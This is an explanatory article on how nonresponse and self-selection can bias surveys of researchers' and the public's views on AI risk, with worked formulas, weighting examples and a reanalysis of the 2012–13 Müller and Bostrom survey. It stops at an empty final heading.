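# Nonresponse and attrition bias in surveys of public and expert opinion on AI risk

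## How missing respondents bias a survey

Nonresponse bias is the error in a survey result that arises because the people who answer differ from those who do not on what the survey measures. It is a concern for claims about opinion on AI risk. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues. Around 40 percent of those who answered put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10 percent or more. But only about 15 percent of the invited researchers responded, so the result could misrepresent the whole group if the other 85 percent hold different views.

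The published results can't show whether the majority who didn't respond worry about AI risk as much as those who did, much less, or more. The margin of error would be the same in each case.

### Which answers go missing

Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list from which the organisers draw the people they invite, such as a file of postal addresses or a list of researchers who published at a few conferences. Some of the people invited never answer anything (unit nonresponse). Others skip a particular question (item nonresponse) or leave before the end (breakoff). When organisers survey the same people again, some who answered the first time no longer take part (panel attrition).

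The bias calculation is the same in all these cases, as long as "respondent" means someone who answered the question being analyzed. A researcher who answers the questions about AI timelines but skips the one about extinction is a nonrespondent for the extinction question.

Nonresponse is only one source of survey error. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the rulebook of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), separates it from coverage error, which comes from people who had no proper chance of an invitation. If a survey draws its invitations from a list of conference authors, it misses an engineer at an AI company who never publishes, and sending more reminders won't fix that. Sampling error arises because a different random set of invitations would have given a slightly different result. The usual margin of error covers only sampling error. Question wording also affects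 results. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task, and separately when they would be able to do every job, the median answers were more than 60 years apart. Both answers came from the same pool of researchers, so better response wouldn't have closed the gap.

### What counts as a response rate

The response rate is the share of eligible invited people who answered, so researchers have to define both "eligible" and "answered". People who leave partway through are hard to classify. AAPOR lets researchers choose the cut-offs, provided they do so before collecting any data. In one of its examples, a person who answers more than 80 percent of the questions counts as a complete interview and a person who answers 50 to 80 percent as a partial one. Anyone who leaves sooner is a breakoff, which AAPOR treats as a kind of refusal. The University of Michigan's *DMSS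 LL Disposition Codes and Outcome Rates* (2025) also counts a sufficient partial as an interview and a breakoff as a nonresponse. A sceptic who gets annoyed and quits early is therefore missing from the results, just like one who deleted the invitation.

In an invented example, the organisers of an AI conference email a survey to all 10,000 authors. Of these, 1,300 finish it and 200 answer enough to count as partial responses. Another 7,000 are eligible but never answer, or stop too early to count. The organisers can't tell whether the remaining 1,500 are eligible. AAPOR's six formulas for the response rate differ in whether they count partial responses and in how many of the people of unknown eligibility they include in the denominator.

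| Rate | Who counts as having answered | Unknown cases in the denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR1 | Completes | All 1,500 | 13.0% |
| RR2 | Completes and partials | All 1,500 | 15.0% |
| RR3 | Completes | An estimated share, here half | 14.1% |
| RR4 | Completes and partials | An estimated share, here half | 16.2% |
| RR5 | Completes | None | 15.3% |
| RR6 | Completes and partials | None | 17.6% |

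AAPOR describes RR3 as the most common of its six response rates in published reports. It tells researchers to explain their estimate of the eligible share and not to choose one to raise the response rate. It also tells them not to write only that "the response rate is X", since readers need to know which of the six it is. For a standing panel, the overall response rate is the product of the rates for recruitment, staying in the panel and answering the survey.

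### Two formulas for the bias

Suppose for simplicity that all 10,000 authors at the invented conference are eligible, so 1,500 replies make a response rate of 15 percent. Suppose also that a quarter of the authors, 2,500 people, are worried, meaning they think AI has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The subject interests them, so 24 percent of them answer, compared with 12 percent of the other 7,500. The organisers receive 600 worried replies and 900 unworried ones. They announce that 40 percent of AI researchers are worried, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, although the true figure is 25 percent.

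Where do the 15 points come from? Write p for the response rate, R for the average among respondents and M for the average among the missing. The true average mixes the two groups in proportion to their size:

true average = p × R + (1 − p) × M

Subtract that from R, which is the published result, and what remains is the error:

bias = (1 − p) × (R − M)

The bias is the share of people who did not respond times the gap in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents. At the conference, 1,900 of the 8,500 nonrespondents, or 22.4 percent, are worried. The gap is 17.6 points and the share who did not respond is 0.85, so the bias is about 15 points.

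Nonresponse bias equals the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the gap between respondents and nonrespondents. A survey with a 15 percent response rate can therefore be unbiased, for example if 40 percent of both groups are worried. If a survey has a 60 percent response rate, but 55 percent of respondents and 25 percent of nonrespondents are worried, the bias is 0.4 × 30, or 12 points. The survey would show a clear majority worried when the true figure is 43 percent. A lower response rate does increase the bias from any given gap, and at 15 percent the same 30-point gap would produce a bias of more than 25 points.

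Nobody knows M, of course. It is also possible to start from individuals, each of whom has a response propensity, the probability that this person answers this survey. Write φ for the propensity and y for the opinion, 1 if worried and 0 if not. A person whose propensity is 0.24 turns up in the results 24 times in 100, so the respondents' average is roughly an average of everyone's opinion in which each person counts in proportion to φ:

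respondent average ≈ mean of (φ × y) ÷ mean of φ

Subtract the true average, the mean of y, and put everything over the mean of φ:

bias ≈ (mean of (φ × y) − mean of φ × mean of y) ÷ mean of φ

The expression in the brackets is the definition of a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

bias ≈ covariance of propensity and opinion ÷ mean propensity

For the conference, the mean of φ × y is 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06, the product of the two means is 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, and the covariance is the difference, 0.0225. Dividing the covariance by 0.15 gives 0.15, or 15 points again.

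Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, breaks the covariance into three factors: how much propensities vary from person to person, how much opinions vary, and the correlation between propensity and opinion. If any of them is zero, there is no bias, however few people answer. A higher response rate can reduce the bias by raising the mean propensity, which is the denominator. Suppose the organisers raised response to 69 percent among the worried and 57 percent among the unworried. The covariance would stay the same, because the groups would still differ by 12 points, but the mean propensity would rise to 60 percent and the bias would fall below 4 points.

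Tourangeau also stresses that nonresponse bias is a property of each estimate, not of the survey as a whole. The same 1,500 replies could give a badly biased estimate of opinion on extinction and a good estimate of which programming language people prefer.

### The two-group correction

For a claim of the form "such a share of researchers hold view V", there is a handy shortcut. Let t be the true share who hold the view. Let people who don't hold it answer at some rate q, and let people who do hold it be k times as likely to answer, so that they answer at rate kq. This k is the relative response rate. The share of respondents who hold the view, r, is then

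r = tkq ÷ (tkq + (1 − t)q)

The q cancels. Solving for t gives

t = r ÷ (r + k(1 − r))

With r at 40 percent and k at 2, the formula gives 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.2), or 25 percent, as expected. The table shows other values.

| Share of respondents holding the view | True share if k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 40% | 57% | 31% | 25% | 18% |
| 70% | 82% | 61% | 54% | 44% |
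| 90% | 95% | 86% | 82% | 75% |

The response rate has dropped out altogether. Given r and k, it makes no difference whether 15 percent answered or 50 percent.

Usually k is unknown, so the formula is more useful for finding how large k would have to be to overturn a claim. A reported majority r is not a majority of all researchers if k exceeds r ÷ (1 − r). That threshold is only 1.22 for a 55 percent majority, but 2.33 for a 70 percent majority, and a selection effect that large would need an explanation. Medians work in much the same way. Suppose half of respondents put the chance of extinction above 5 percent, and researchers with that view were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. Then only a third of all researchers hold that view, and the true median is lower than the published one.

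The model is crude because worry comes in degrees, and a single k divides people into only two groups. But anyone who uses it to dismiss or defend a survey has to give a value for k.

### Weighting, and when it fails

Pollsters usually correct for nonresponse by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as age or education. Weighting can remove the bias completely. Suppose 4,000 of the conference authors are academics, 40 percent of whom are worried, and 6,000 work in industry, 15 percent of whom are worried. Overall, 25 percent are worried, as before. This time, worry doesn't affect who answers within either sector, but academics have more time for surveys, so 24 percent of them reply, compared with 9 percent of the industry authors. The survey gets 960 academic replies, 384 of them from worried authors,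 and 540 industry replies, 81 of them from worried authors, so the raw result is 31 percent. Weighting each sector by its true share of the population gives 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15, which is the correct 25 percent.

In the original example, worried people answer at a rate of 24 percent and unworried people at 12 percent, whatever their employer. Among academic respondents 57 percent are worried, and among industry respondents 26 percent. Weighting by sector gives an estimate of 38.5 percent, which removes 1.5 points of a 15-point error. The organisers would probably feel reassured, because academics make up 45 percent of their respondents and 40 percent of the authors, which looks like a decent match.

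Weighting removes nonresponse bias when respondents and nonrespondents within each weighting group think alike, but leaves most of it in place when they don't. Dominitz and Manski (2024) go further in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, arguing that when a pollster knows nothing about the views of nonrespondents, data on respondents' backgrounds can't reduce the possible bias at all. They cite earlier work by Horowitz and Manski in which conventional weighting could even make the bias worse.

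Election polls offer a rare check on nonresponse bias because their estimates can be compared with the actual vote. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined the 60,000 Americans in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The study matched adults from census data to similar people, on traits like gender and race, among the survey takers of the polling firm YouGov. Before weighting, its estimates of Donald Trump's state vote shares were typically off by 13 points, and nearly always too low. Even among people who had certainly voted, the typical error was 12 points. For Kamala Harris, it was 5 points among all respondents. The study's final weights, which used the actual election result, reduced Trump's error to 9 points. Chooi reduced it to 5 by assuming that Trump voters would avoid the survey about as much as they had in 2016.

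That correction requires results from a previous election. AI researchers have never all voted on extinction risk, so a survey of them can't be corrected this way.

### Worst-case bounds, and why a bigger sample doesn't help

An analyst can put bounds on the true share without assuming anything about the missing people. The true share is p × r if none of them hold the view and p × r + (1 − p) if all of them do. The distance between these worst-case bounds is 1 − p, the nonresponse rate. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, gives an example in which a quarter of people are missing and a result of 50 percent could mean a true share anywhere from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. The paper dismisses such ranges as meaninglessly wide unless nonresponse is very small. At the invented conference, the bounds run from 6 to 91 percent.

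Dominitz and Manski think pollsters should publish them anyway, in the form of a "total margin of error". They took a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4 percent. The conventional result, leaving out the undecided, was 54.4 percent for Trump, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about nonrespondents, it becomes 50.1 percent plus or minus 49.3. (The two margins are on slightly different scales. The 2.5 is a standard 95 percent margin, while the 49.3 is the root of the largest possible mean squared error.)

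An estimate of 50 plus or minus 49 is of little use, but the paper also shows how modest assumptions narrow it. If between 30 and 70 percent of nonrespondents back Trump, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If support for Trump is between 0 and 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5 plus or minus 5.1. Almost all the precision comes from the analyst's assumptions about people who didn't respond.

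A larger sample won't fix this bias. If the conference survey went to 100,000 authors with the same propensities to respond, 15,000 would reply. The estimate would still be 40 percent when the true figure is 25, but the margin of error would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.8. Dominitz and Manski's figure of 49.3 would not change even with unlimited respondents.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much a biased sample is really worth. Start from the covariance formula, but in place of each person's probability of answering put what actually happened, 1 if they answered and 0 if not. The mean of these ones and zeros is f, the fraction of the population in the data, and their standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing the covariance as correlation times the two standard deviations, and dividing by f, gives

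error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any sample, random or not. The number of respondents, n, appears only as a fraction of the population.

In a random sample, the correlation ρ is almost zero and gets closer to zero as the population grows. Self-selection moves ρ further from zero, and even a small ρ makes a large sample far less accurate. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters from 2016 election data. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, around 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi found the same effect at state level in 2024, with 4,222 respondents in Texas equivalent to a random sample of 19, and 88 in Wyoming equivalent to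 one of 17. For the invented conference, ρ is larger, at about 0.15, and the 1,500 replies are only as accurate as those of about eight authors chosen at random who all answered.

Meng's derivation assumes that the recorded answers are accurate. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the use of this framework on COVID-19 surveys, objects that it leaves out errors other than sampling bias and does little to show whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. The objection is fair, and it matters for AI surveys because if the same kinds of people skip every round, a survey may get the level of opinion wrong but the change between rounds roughly right.

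### Do response rates predict bias?

Researchers can estimate nonresponse bias when they have information about the people who did not answer. The sampling frame may list everyone's age or medical visits, or a follow-up study may reach some of the people who refused. In 2006 the survey methodologist Robert Groves gathered 319 such estimates from 30 studies. *Fieldwork effort, response rate, and the distribution of survey outcomes*, a review by Sturgis, Williams and colleagues, reports that the correlation between response rate and size of bias was 0.33, which means response rates accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in bias.

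Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, enlarged the collection to 59 studies, with 959 estimates, and found a weaker link between response rate and bias. Sturgis and colleagues summarise the finding as no association. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the same data. Tourangeau later reported that they had dropped four estimates that looked faulty and found a correlation of −0.19 between a study's response rate and the relative bias of each estimate. Higher response rates went with smaller bias but explained less than 4 percent of the variation.

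They then averaged the bias within each study before comparing studies, and the correlations got stronger. One version reached −0.55, which is about 30 percent of the variation, but other ways of weighting the studies gave values nearer to −0.2, so the top figure deserves some caution. By their main calculation, between 21 and 40 percent of the total variation in bias was between studies. The rest was between questions in the same study, where the same people were missing.

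Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, found that phone polls with low response rates overstate the share of adults who took part in a sports or recreation group in the past year by about 16 points. Presumably, people who join groups are also more likely to answer surveys. Pew found no bias that large on party loyalty or religion.

Later studies have mostly had similar results. Sturgis and colleagues examined how estimates for more than 540 questions changed as interviewers made repeated visits to the same addresses in six British face-to-face surveys, which had response rates of 54 to 76 percent. The estimates differed from the final ones by an average of only 1.6 points after one visit and 0.7 points after three. They also describe an experiment in which Keeter and colleagues used the same questionnaire in a quick phone survey with a 36 percent response rate and a slower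 one with a 61 percent response rate. The results differed by an average of 2 points across 91 measures.

This evidence is more reassuring about reluctant people who eventually answer than about people who never do. The British comparison is between early respondents and all respondents, so it leaves out the 24 to 46 percent who never responded. The older meta-analyses include nonrespondents, but only on information that was already recorded about them, and no register records how worried a person is about AI. Sturgis and colleagues also warn that such information is unlikely to be typical of what surveys ask about.

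### What this means for a 60 or 70 percent minimum

The evidence doesn't support any response-rate cutoff below which a survey result means little. People who distrust AI surveys sometimes cite 60 or 70 percent as such a cutoff, and some medical journals, including *JAMA*, ask for rates of around 60 percent. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, call nonresponse rates poor indicators of nonresponse error and complain that both the profession and the public have learned to treat them as a mark of quality. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reject the idea that efforts to raise response rates reliably reduce bias. AAPOR holds that the response rate can't establish whether a survey has nonresponse error, or how much.

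A high response rate limits how far nonresponse can bias a survey. Suppose 60 percent of people answered and 40 percent of them hold a view. If every nonrespondent disagrees, the true share is 24 percent, and people who hold the view were about 2.1 times as likely to respond as people who don't (k ≈ 2.1). Selection in favor of the view can't be stronger than that. At a response rate of 15 percent, the same calculation gives a true share of 6 percent and a k of more than 10. A selection effect that large would be very strange, but ruling it out takes evidence other than the response rate, such as what the invitation said the survey was about and whether people who care about a subject are much more likely to answer questions about it.

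## Does interest in the topic decide who answers?

Interest in a survey's subject makes people more likely to answer, but the effect was moderate in the main experiment on the question. People offered a survey on a subject likely to interest them had about 40 percent higher odds of agreeing than people offered another subject. That effect is much weaker than the one at the invented AI conference, where worried authors were twice as likely to answer as unworried ones. Surveys about AI risk could still be unusual, because the invitation may name an alarming subject, the sponsor may have well-known views on it, and some of the people invited think the question is silly.

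### Leverage and salience

Groves, Singer and Corning proposed leverage-salience theory, a standard account of why people take surveys, in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000). Under this theory, a person's decision depends on features of the request, such as the survey's topic, sponsor, payment and length. A feature's leverage is how strongly it inclines that person toward or against taking part, and its salience is how prominent it is when they decide. The same topic can therefore attract one person and put off another, and a feature nobody notices has no effect.

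The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that people agree, on this theory, when the expected value of taking part is positive overall. A simple way to write this is

appeal of the request = sum over all features of (leverage × salience)

Suppose two researchers get an email about a 20-minute survey on whether AI could cause human extinction. Its length has a leverage of −2 for both of them. The topic has a leverage of +3 for the first, who is worried about AI, and −1 for the second, who finds the question silly. If both features are fully visible, with a salience of 1, the totals are +1 and −3, and only the worried researcher answers. A payment worth +4 to each would raise the totals to +5 and +1, so both would answer and the topic would no longer decide who responds.

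Hiding the topic also helps. If the topic's salience is 0, the two researchers have the same total, and any payment worth more than 2 is enough for both to respond. AI Impacts used a vague invitation in 2023, presumably for this reason. But people learn the topic once they open the survey, and the sceptic may leave then. The organiser can at least count the people who leave partway and see which question they had reached.

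The theory also predicts that if the topic draws people in, the bias should appear mainly in questions related to that topic. Payment should reduce the bias, because it gives uninterested people a reason to take part. Similarly, in the 2000 paper, payment made less difference to people who were involved in their communities, and who presumably already had a reason to help.

### Experiments on topic interest

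An ordinary survey can't easily test the theory, because nobody knows how interested the nonrespondents were. To avoid this problem, Groves, Presser and Dipko drew samples from five populations whose likely interests they knew in advance (teachers, for example, probably care about schools) in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They combined these samples with five survey topics and two payment conditions. Some people in each population therefore got a request on a topic that matched their likely interests and others got a different topic, which separates interest in the topic from a general willingness to take surveys.

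The 40 percent figure from this experiment describes how people reacted when they first heard what the survey was about. The experimenters suspected that the effect would be much larger if the introduction emphasized the topic more. They also noted that the effect on the total response rate is smaller, because many people never hear the introduction or can't take part because of illness or language.

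The odds of answering are the chance of answering divided by the chance of not answering. If 15 percent of uninterested people answer, their odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.18. If interested people's odds are 40 percent higher, just under 20 percent of them answer, so the relative response rate, k, is about 1.3. At the invented conference, the worried authors' odds of answering were 2.3 times those of the unworried authors.

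Interest in the topic causes a large bias in measured worry only if interest and worry are closely correlated. Suppose k is 1.3 for interest and 40 percent of respondents are worried. If every worried researcher is interested in the survey and no unworried researcher is, the true share of worried researchers is 34 percent. That is close to the largest error this effect could cause, because many unworried people also find AI interesting. If 80 percent of worried researchers and 50 percent of unworried ones are interested, their response rates are 18.8 and 17.4 percent, so k for worry is only 1.08 and the true share is 38 percent.

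The National Research Council cites the experiment as showing that refusals cause error on topic-related questions when the topic affects who takes part. In 2006 Groves and colleagues published further randomised experiments in which they tried to produce nonresponse bias on purpose. They announced topics that some of the people invited cared about more than others did, and they varied the payment. The results were mixed, which suggests that naming the topic does not automatically cause bias.

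In a German study cited by Keusch in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, 92 percent of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason to take part in a survey. But these respondents had all taken part, and what people say about their motives is weaker evidence than what they do when the topic changes. Keusch also cites earlier work on email, which found that interest in the topic named in the subject line strongly influences whether people open or delete the message. That finding is more worrying for surveys of AI researchers, who usually get their invitations by email.

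### Too many volunteers

A survey can attract an unusual group of respondents for reasons unrelated to its topic. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys* (2012) compared a standard phone poll of 1,507 American adults, which had a response rate of 9 percent, with government surveys that had response rates of at least 75 percent. The last column of the table gives the relative response rate that would explain each gap between the poll and the government surveys if nonresponse were the only cause.

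| In the past year, unless stated | Pew poll | Government survey | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered to vote (citizens, currently) | 75% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Talked with neighbours (past week) | 58% | 41% | 2.0 |
| Volunteered for an organisation | 55% | 27% | 3.3 |
| Contacted a public official | 31% | 10% | 4.0 |

Pew had already weighted its poll to match the population on demographic traits. These questions were worded almost identically to the government's, but the surrounding questions were different, and Pew attributes the gaps to nonresponse "at least partly". The true values of k are therefore probably somewhat lower than these estimates. Even so, the estimates suggest that k is sometimes well above 1.3, at least for traits close to a person's general willingness to help.

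Pew also ran a second poll with much more effort. Over more than two months, interviewers called landline numbers up to 25 times and offered payments of $10 to $20. The response rate rose to 22 percent, but the share of volunteers among respondents was 56 percent, no better than in the first poll.

Weighting on demographics can't correct for the surplus of people who do volunteer work among survey respondents. The National Research Council describes a study by Abraham and colleagues in which volunteers were more likely to respond to surveys than non-volunteers, even within the same demographic groups. This surplus has probably grown as response rates have fallen.

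Yet the surplus did little damage to Pew's results on political opinion. When Pew reweighted its poll so that 27 percent of the sample were volunteers, support for a smaller government with fewer services fell from 52 to 49 percent. The share of Republicans and people leaning Republican fell from 41 to 39 percent. The reason is simple arithmetic. The poll had 28 points too many volunteers, and 56 percent of volunteers wanted smaller government, against 46 percent of non-volunteers. Multiplying the surplus by the gap gives the error:

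0.28 × 10 points = 2.8 points

Weekly church attendance, where volunteers and non-volunteers differed by 18 points, fell by 6 points after the reweighting.

The same calculation works for interest in AI. Suppose a survey overrepresents people who are keen on the subject by 28 percentage points. If the share who are worried is 20 points higher among them than among everyone else, the survey overstates worry by 5.6 points. If the gap is 40 points, the error is about 11 points. The gap could be much larger for worry about AI risk than for party and ideology, so Pew's reassuring result on those doesn't carry over. Correcting for one sign of engagement also doesn't necessarily correct for the others. After the reweighting, 26 percent of Pew's sample still said they had contacted an official, compared with a government figure of 10 percent.

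Pew also looked up households with landlines in commercial databases, which included the ones that hadn't responded. Responding households were more likely to have voted in 2010, by 54 to 44 percent, and more likely to have an interest in politics, by 31 to 25 percent. But 17 percent of both groups were registered Republicans, while 23 percent of responding households and 22 percent of the others were registered Democrats. The poll attracted people who were more political than average without favouring either party. (Some of the gap in interests may come from patchier data on the households that didn't respond.)

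An AI survey might also attract both camps equally, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, Trump voters avoided the 2024 Cooperative Election Study far more than Harris voters did.

### The sponsor

A survey's sponsor can also affect whether people respond. The National Research Council describes a 1978 meta-analysis of mail surveys by Heberlein and Baumgartner, in which government sponsorship and a topic of interest to the people invited both raised response rates. Market research for a particular company lowered them, although a later replication by Goyder didn't find that effect. For phone surveys, the Council lists dislike of the sponsor and the topic of the survey among the main reasons people refuse.

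These findings concern how many people respond, but the risk for AI surveys is that the sponsor's name discourages people on one side of the debate from responding. A researcher who shares an AI safety group's concerns may be glad to help it, while one who considers the group alarmist may delete the email. An AI company's name might have the opposite effect. This follows from the theory, but the mail studies don't measure how large the effect would be.

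### Evidence about AI

Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, asked people directly whether they would join a survey panel that involved AI. In a hybrid panel, both people and language models provide the answers, and a model might fill in questions that a participant skips or answer in that person's place. In June 2026 the researchers invited 6,032 German residents on Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for pay. Of these, 1,260 started the survey and 1,201 finished it. (The researchers offered only about 1,200 places, so the share who took part isn't a normal response rate.)

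About 83 percent of respondents said they would be likely to join an ordinary panel, but only 69 percent said the same of a hybrid one. On a standard 1-to-5 scale of attitudes towards AI, those likely to join the hybrid panel averaged 3.63 and those unlikely to join averaged 3.13. Those likely to join were also more often men and placed themselves further to the right politically (4.86 versus 4.26 on an 11-point scale). The two groups did not clearly differ in education.

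If everyone did as they said, the resulting panel would have too favourable a view of AI. The formula for nonresponse bias gives the size of the error:

0.31 × (3.63 − 3.13) ≈ 0.16 points

The study measured stated willingness, and people don't always do what they say they would. Everyone who answered had also just accepted a paid survey, so people who avoid surveys altogether were already missing. A larger problem is that a hybrid panel involves an AI learning from people's answers and speaking for them. Someone who distrusts AI has a good reason to refuse that, but the reason doesn't apply to a questionnaire about AI policy, which they might even be keen to fill in. Romberg and colleagues asked about different versions of the panel, and far more people were willing to join when the AI had little autonomy and no sensitive data and the pay was high. This fits leverage-salience theory, but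 it suggests people were reacting to what the AI would do with their data.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the talk. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was already in the range of 40 to 60 percent. The AI researchers who answered nearly the same question for AI Impacts in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent.

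Self-selection probably explains a good part of that gap, but the comparison is rough. Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from ranges instead of entering a number. More than two years of AI progress also separated the two results. Attending an evening talk with such a title takes more commitment than answering an email, so self-selection should be weaker in a survey.

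Before the talk, attendees who knew a lot about the arguments for AI risk were not significantly more worried than those who knew little. Newcomers who chose to come were also worried, so the high average wasn't due only to people who had studied the subject.

### Which way would the bias go?

These findings support four explanations of who answers AI surveys, all of which can be true at once. Worried people may answer because they care about the danger, and enthusiasts because they like the technology. Sceptics may refuse because they reject the premise of the questions, and uninterested people may not bother. The table applies these explanations to the 10,000 authors at the invented conference, with made-up response rates.

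| Group | Share of authors | Response rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 24% | 38% |
| Enthusiastic | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| Sceptical of the question | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| Uninterested | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The survey overstates the share of worried authors by 13 points, even though enthusiasts are just as likely to respond. If the enthusiasts' response rate rose to 40 percent, the published figure would still be 32 percent, 7 points too high. The survey overstates worry whenever worried authors respond at a higher rate than all authors combined, about 16 percent in the table, so showing that enthusiasts also respond does not rule out this bias. If only 12 percent of worried authors responded and the other rates stayed the same, the survey would slightly understate worry, at 24 percent.

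The evidence is strongest that people uninterested in a survey's topic are less likely to respond, since the 2004 experiment tested this directly on topics other than AI risk. But it doesn't show what these people would say about AI risk. They may be unworried because they have never thought about it, or they may be as worried as anyone but busy with other things.

The Harvard audience suggests that worry can motivate people to attend, while the German study suggests that people who like AI are more willing to join a project that uses it. Neither shows who answers an ordinary survey about AI. In Pew's database comparison, responding households were slightly more likely to own a computer (72 percent versus 67 percent) but no more likely to be heavy internet users. Interest in technology made little difference there, but that was a general poll of landline households in 2012.

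At least one sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is documented as having refused to answer a 2012–13 survey about machine intelligence because he considered the questionnaire biased. Refusals in phone surveys show that people commonly object to a survey's topic or sponsor. Neither his case nor the phone surveys show what share of sceptical AI researchers refuse, which is needed to calculate k.

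Organisers could measure much of this effect with a randomised test of the invitation, which none of these studies ran. The organisers would tell a random half of a list of researchers that the survey is about the risk of human extinction from AI, tell the other half only that it is about their field, and ask both halves the same questions. If respondents in the first half were more worried, the topic would be affecting either who answers or how they answer. To separate the two, the organisers could compare respondents with nonrespondents on something recorded before the survey, such as whether they had signed a public statement about AI risk.

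## The 2012–13 Müller and Bostrom survey

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, emailed a short questionnaire about the future of AI to 549 people. The 170 who answered gave, on average, an 18 percent chance of an "existential catastrophe" (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Most of them had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and these attendees gave much higher figures than the other respondents. Correcting for the attendees' higher response rates lowers the average to about 12 percent.

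The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist one day and divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 18 percent is therefore an average of respondents' probabilities, not a share of respondents, and it excludes any doubt about whether HLMI will ever exist.

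### Who answered

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean chance of catastrophe | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% | 2048 |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% | 2050 |
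| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% | 2040 |

Müller had organised the 2011 philosophy conference in Thessaloniki. He and Bostrom organised one of the two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), hosted the other, and announced the survey there about ten days before sending it. AGI researchers want to build machines with broad, human-like abilities, while most AI researchers work on narrower tasks. Müller and Bostrom reached the Greek researchers only through a mailing list, so they couldn't tell which members had replied. They identified the most-cited authors using Microsoft's academic search engine.

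Müller and Bostrom say conference attendees responded more often because they knew who was writing to them, while most people in the other two groups probably didn't. Interest in the topic could explain the AGI researchers' response just as well. It is a weaker explanation for the philosophy conference, where half the attendees answered even though many were critical of big claims about AI progress.

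### Reweighting the groups

A pooled average counts each group in proportion to the number of people who answered:

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 17.0 percent

(The published figure is 18. Rounding of the group means and of the total could together explain a difference of up to about one point, and some respondents may have skipped the question.) Counting each group in proportion to the number invited gives a lower figure:

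(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) ÷ 549 = 11.9 percent

The two conference groups made up 36 percent of the people invited but 68 percent of those who answered, and the second formula corrects for this. It also lowers the combined probability of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome from 31 to 25 percent. The mean year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moves only from 2081 to 2087. Reweighting the median would require the individual answers, but the result must lie between the lowest and highest group medians, 2040 and 2050, so it could not be earlier than the published median of 2040.

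Reweighting can't correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents in the same group. If nonrespondents in every group would have given half the probability that respondents gave, the average for all 549 people would be about 9 percent. If they would have given a probability 50 percent higher than respondents did, the average would be about 15 percent. The Greek association matters most because its 26 replies carry 46 percent of the weight. Each of those replies stands for almost ten people, compared with one and a half for each AGI reply.

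Reweighting also can't correct for the choice of groups. The 549 people aren't a sample of any profession, and the Greeks count most in the new average only because their association had 250 members. If it had had 2,500 members with the same views, the average would have been 7 percent.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh mainly criticized the choice of groups. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that AGI researchers were both the most willing to answer and inclined to expect HLMI early. He asked 200 authors from two major AI conferences when there would be a 50 percent chance of HLMI, and their median answer was 2061. Among readers of a news article about AI, who were mostly not experts, the median answer was 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's pooled result.

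Walsh's survey is an imperfect test. He gives no response rate for the AI authors, so they may have been an unusual group too. He also included "never" among eight answers, while Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their averages. The AGI researchers' earlier dates aren't necessarily wrong, either. *Superintelligence reading group 2 forecasting AI*, a 2014 discussion of these surveys, notes that people close to AGI research may expect it to succeed because they understand it better.

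### Dreyfus's refusal

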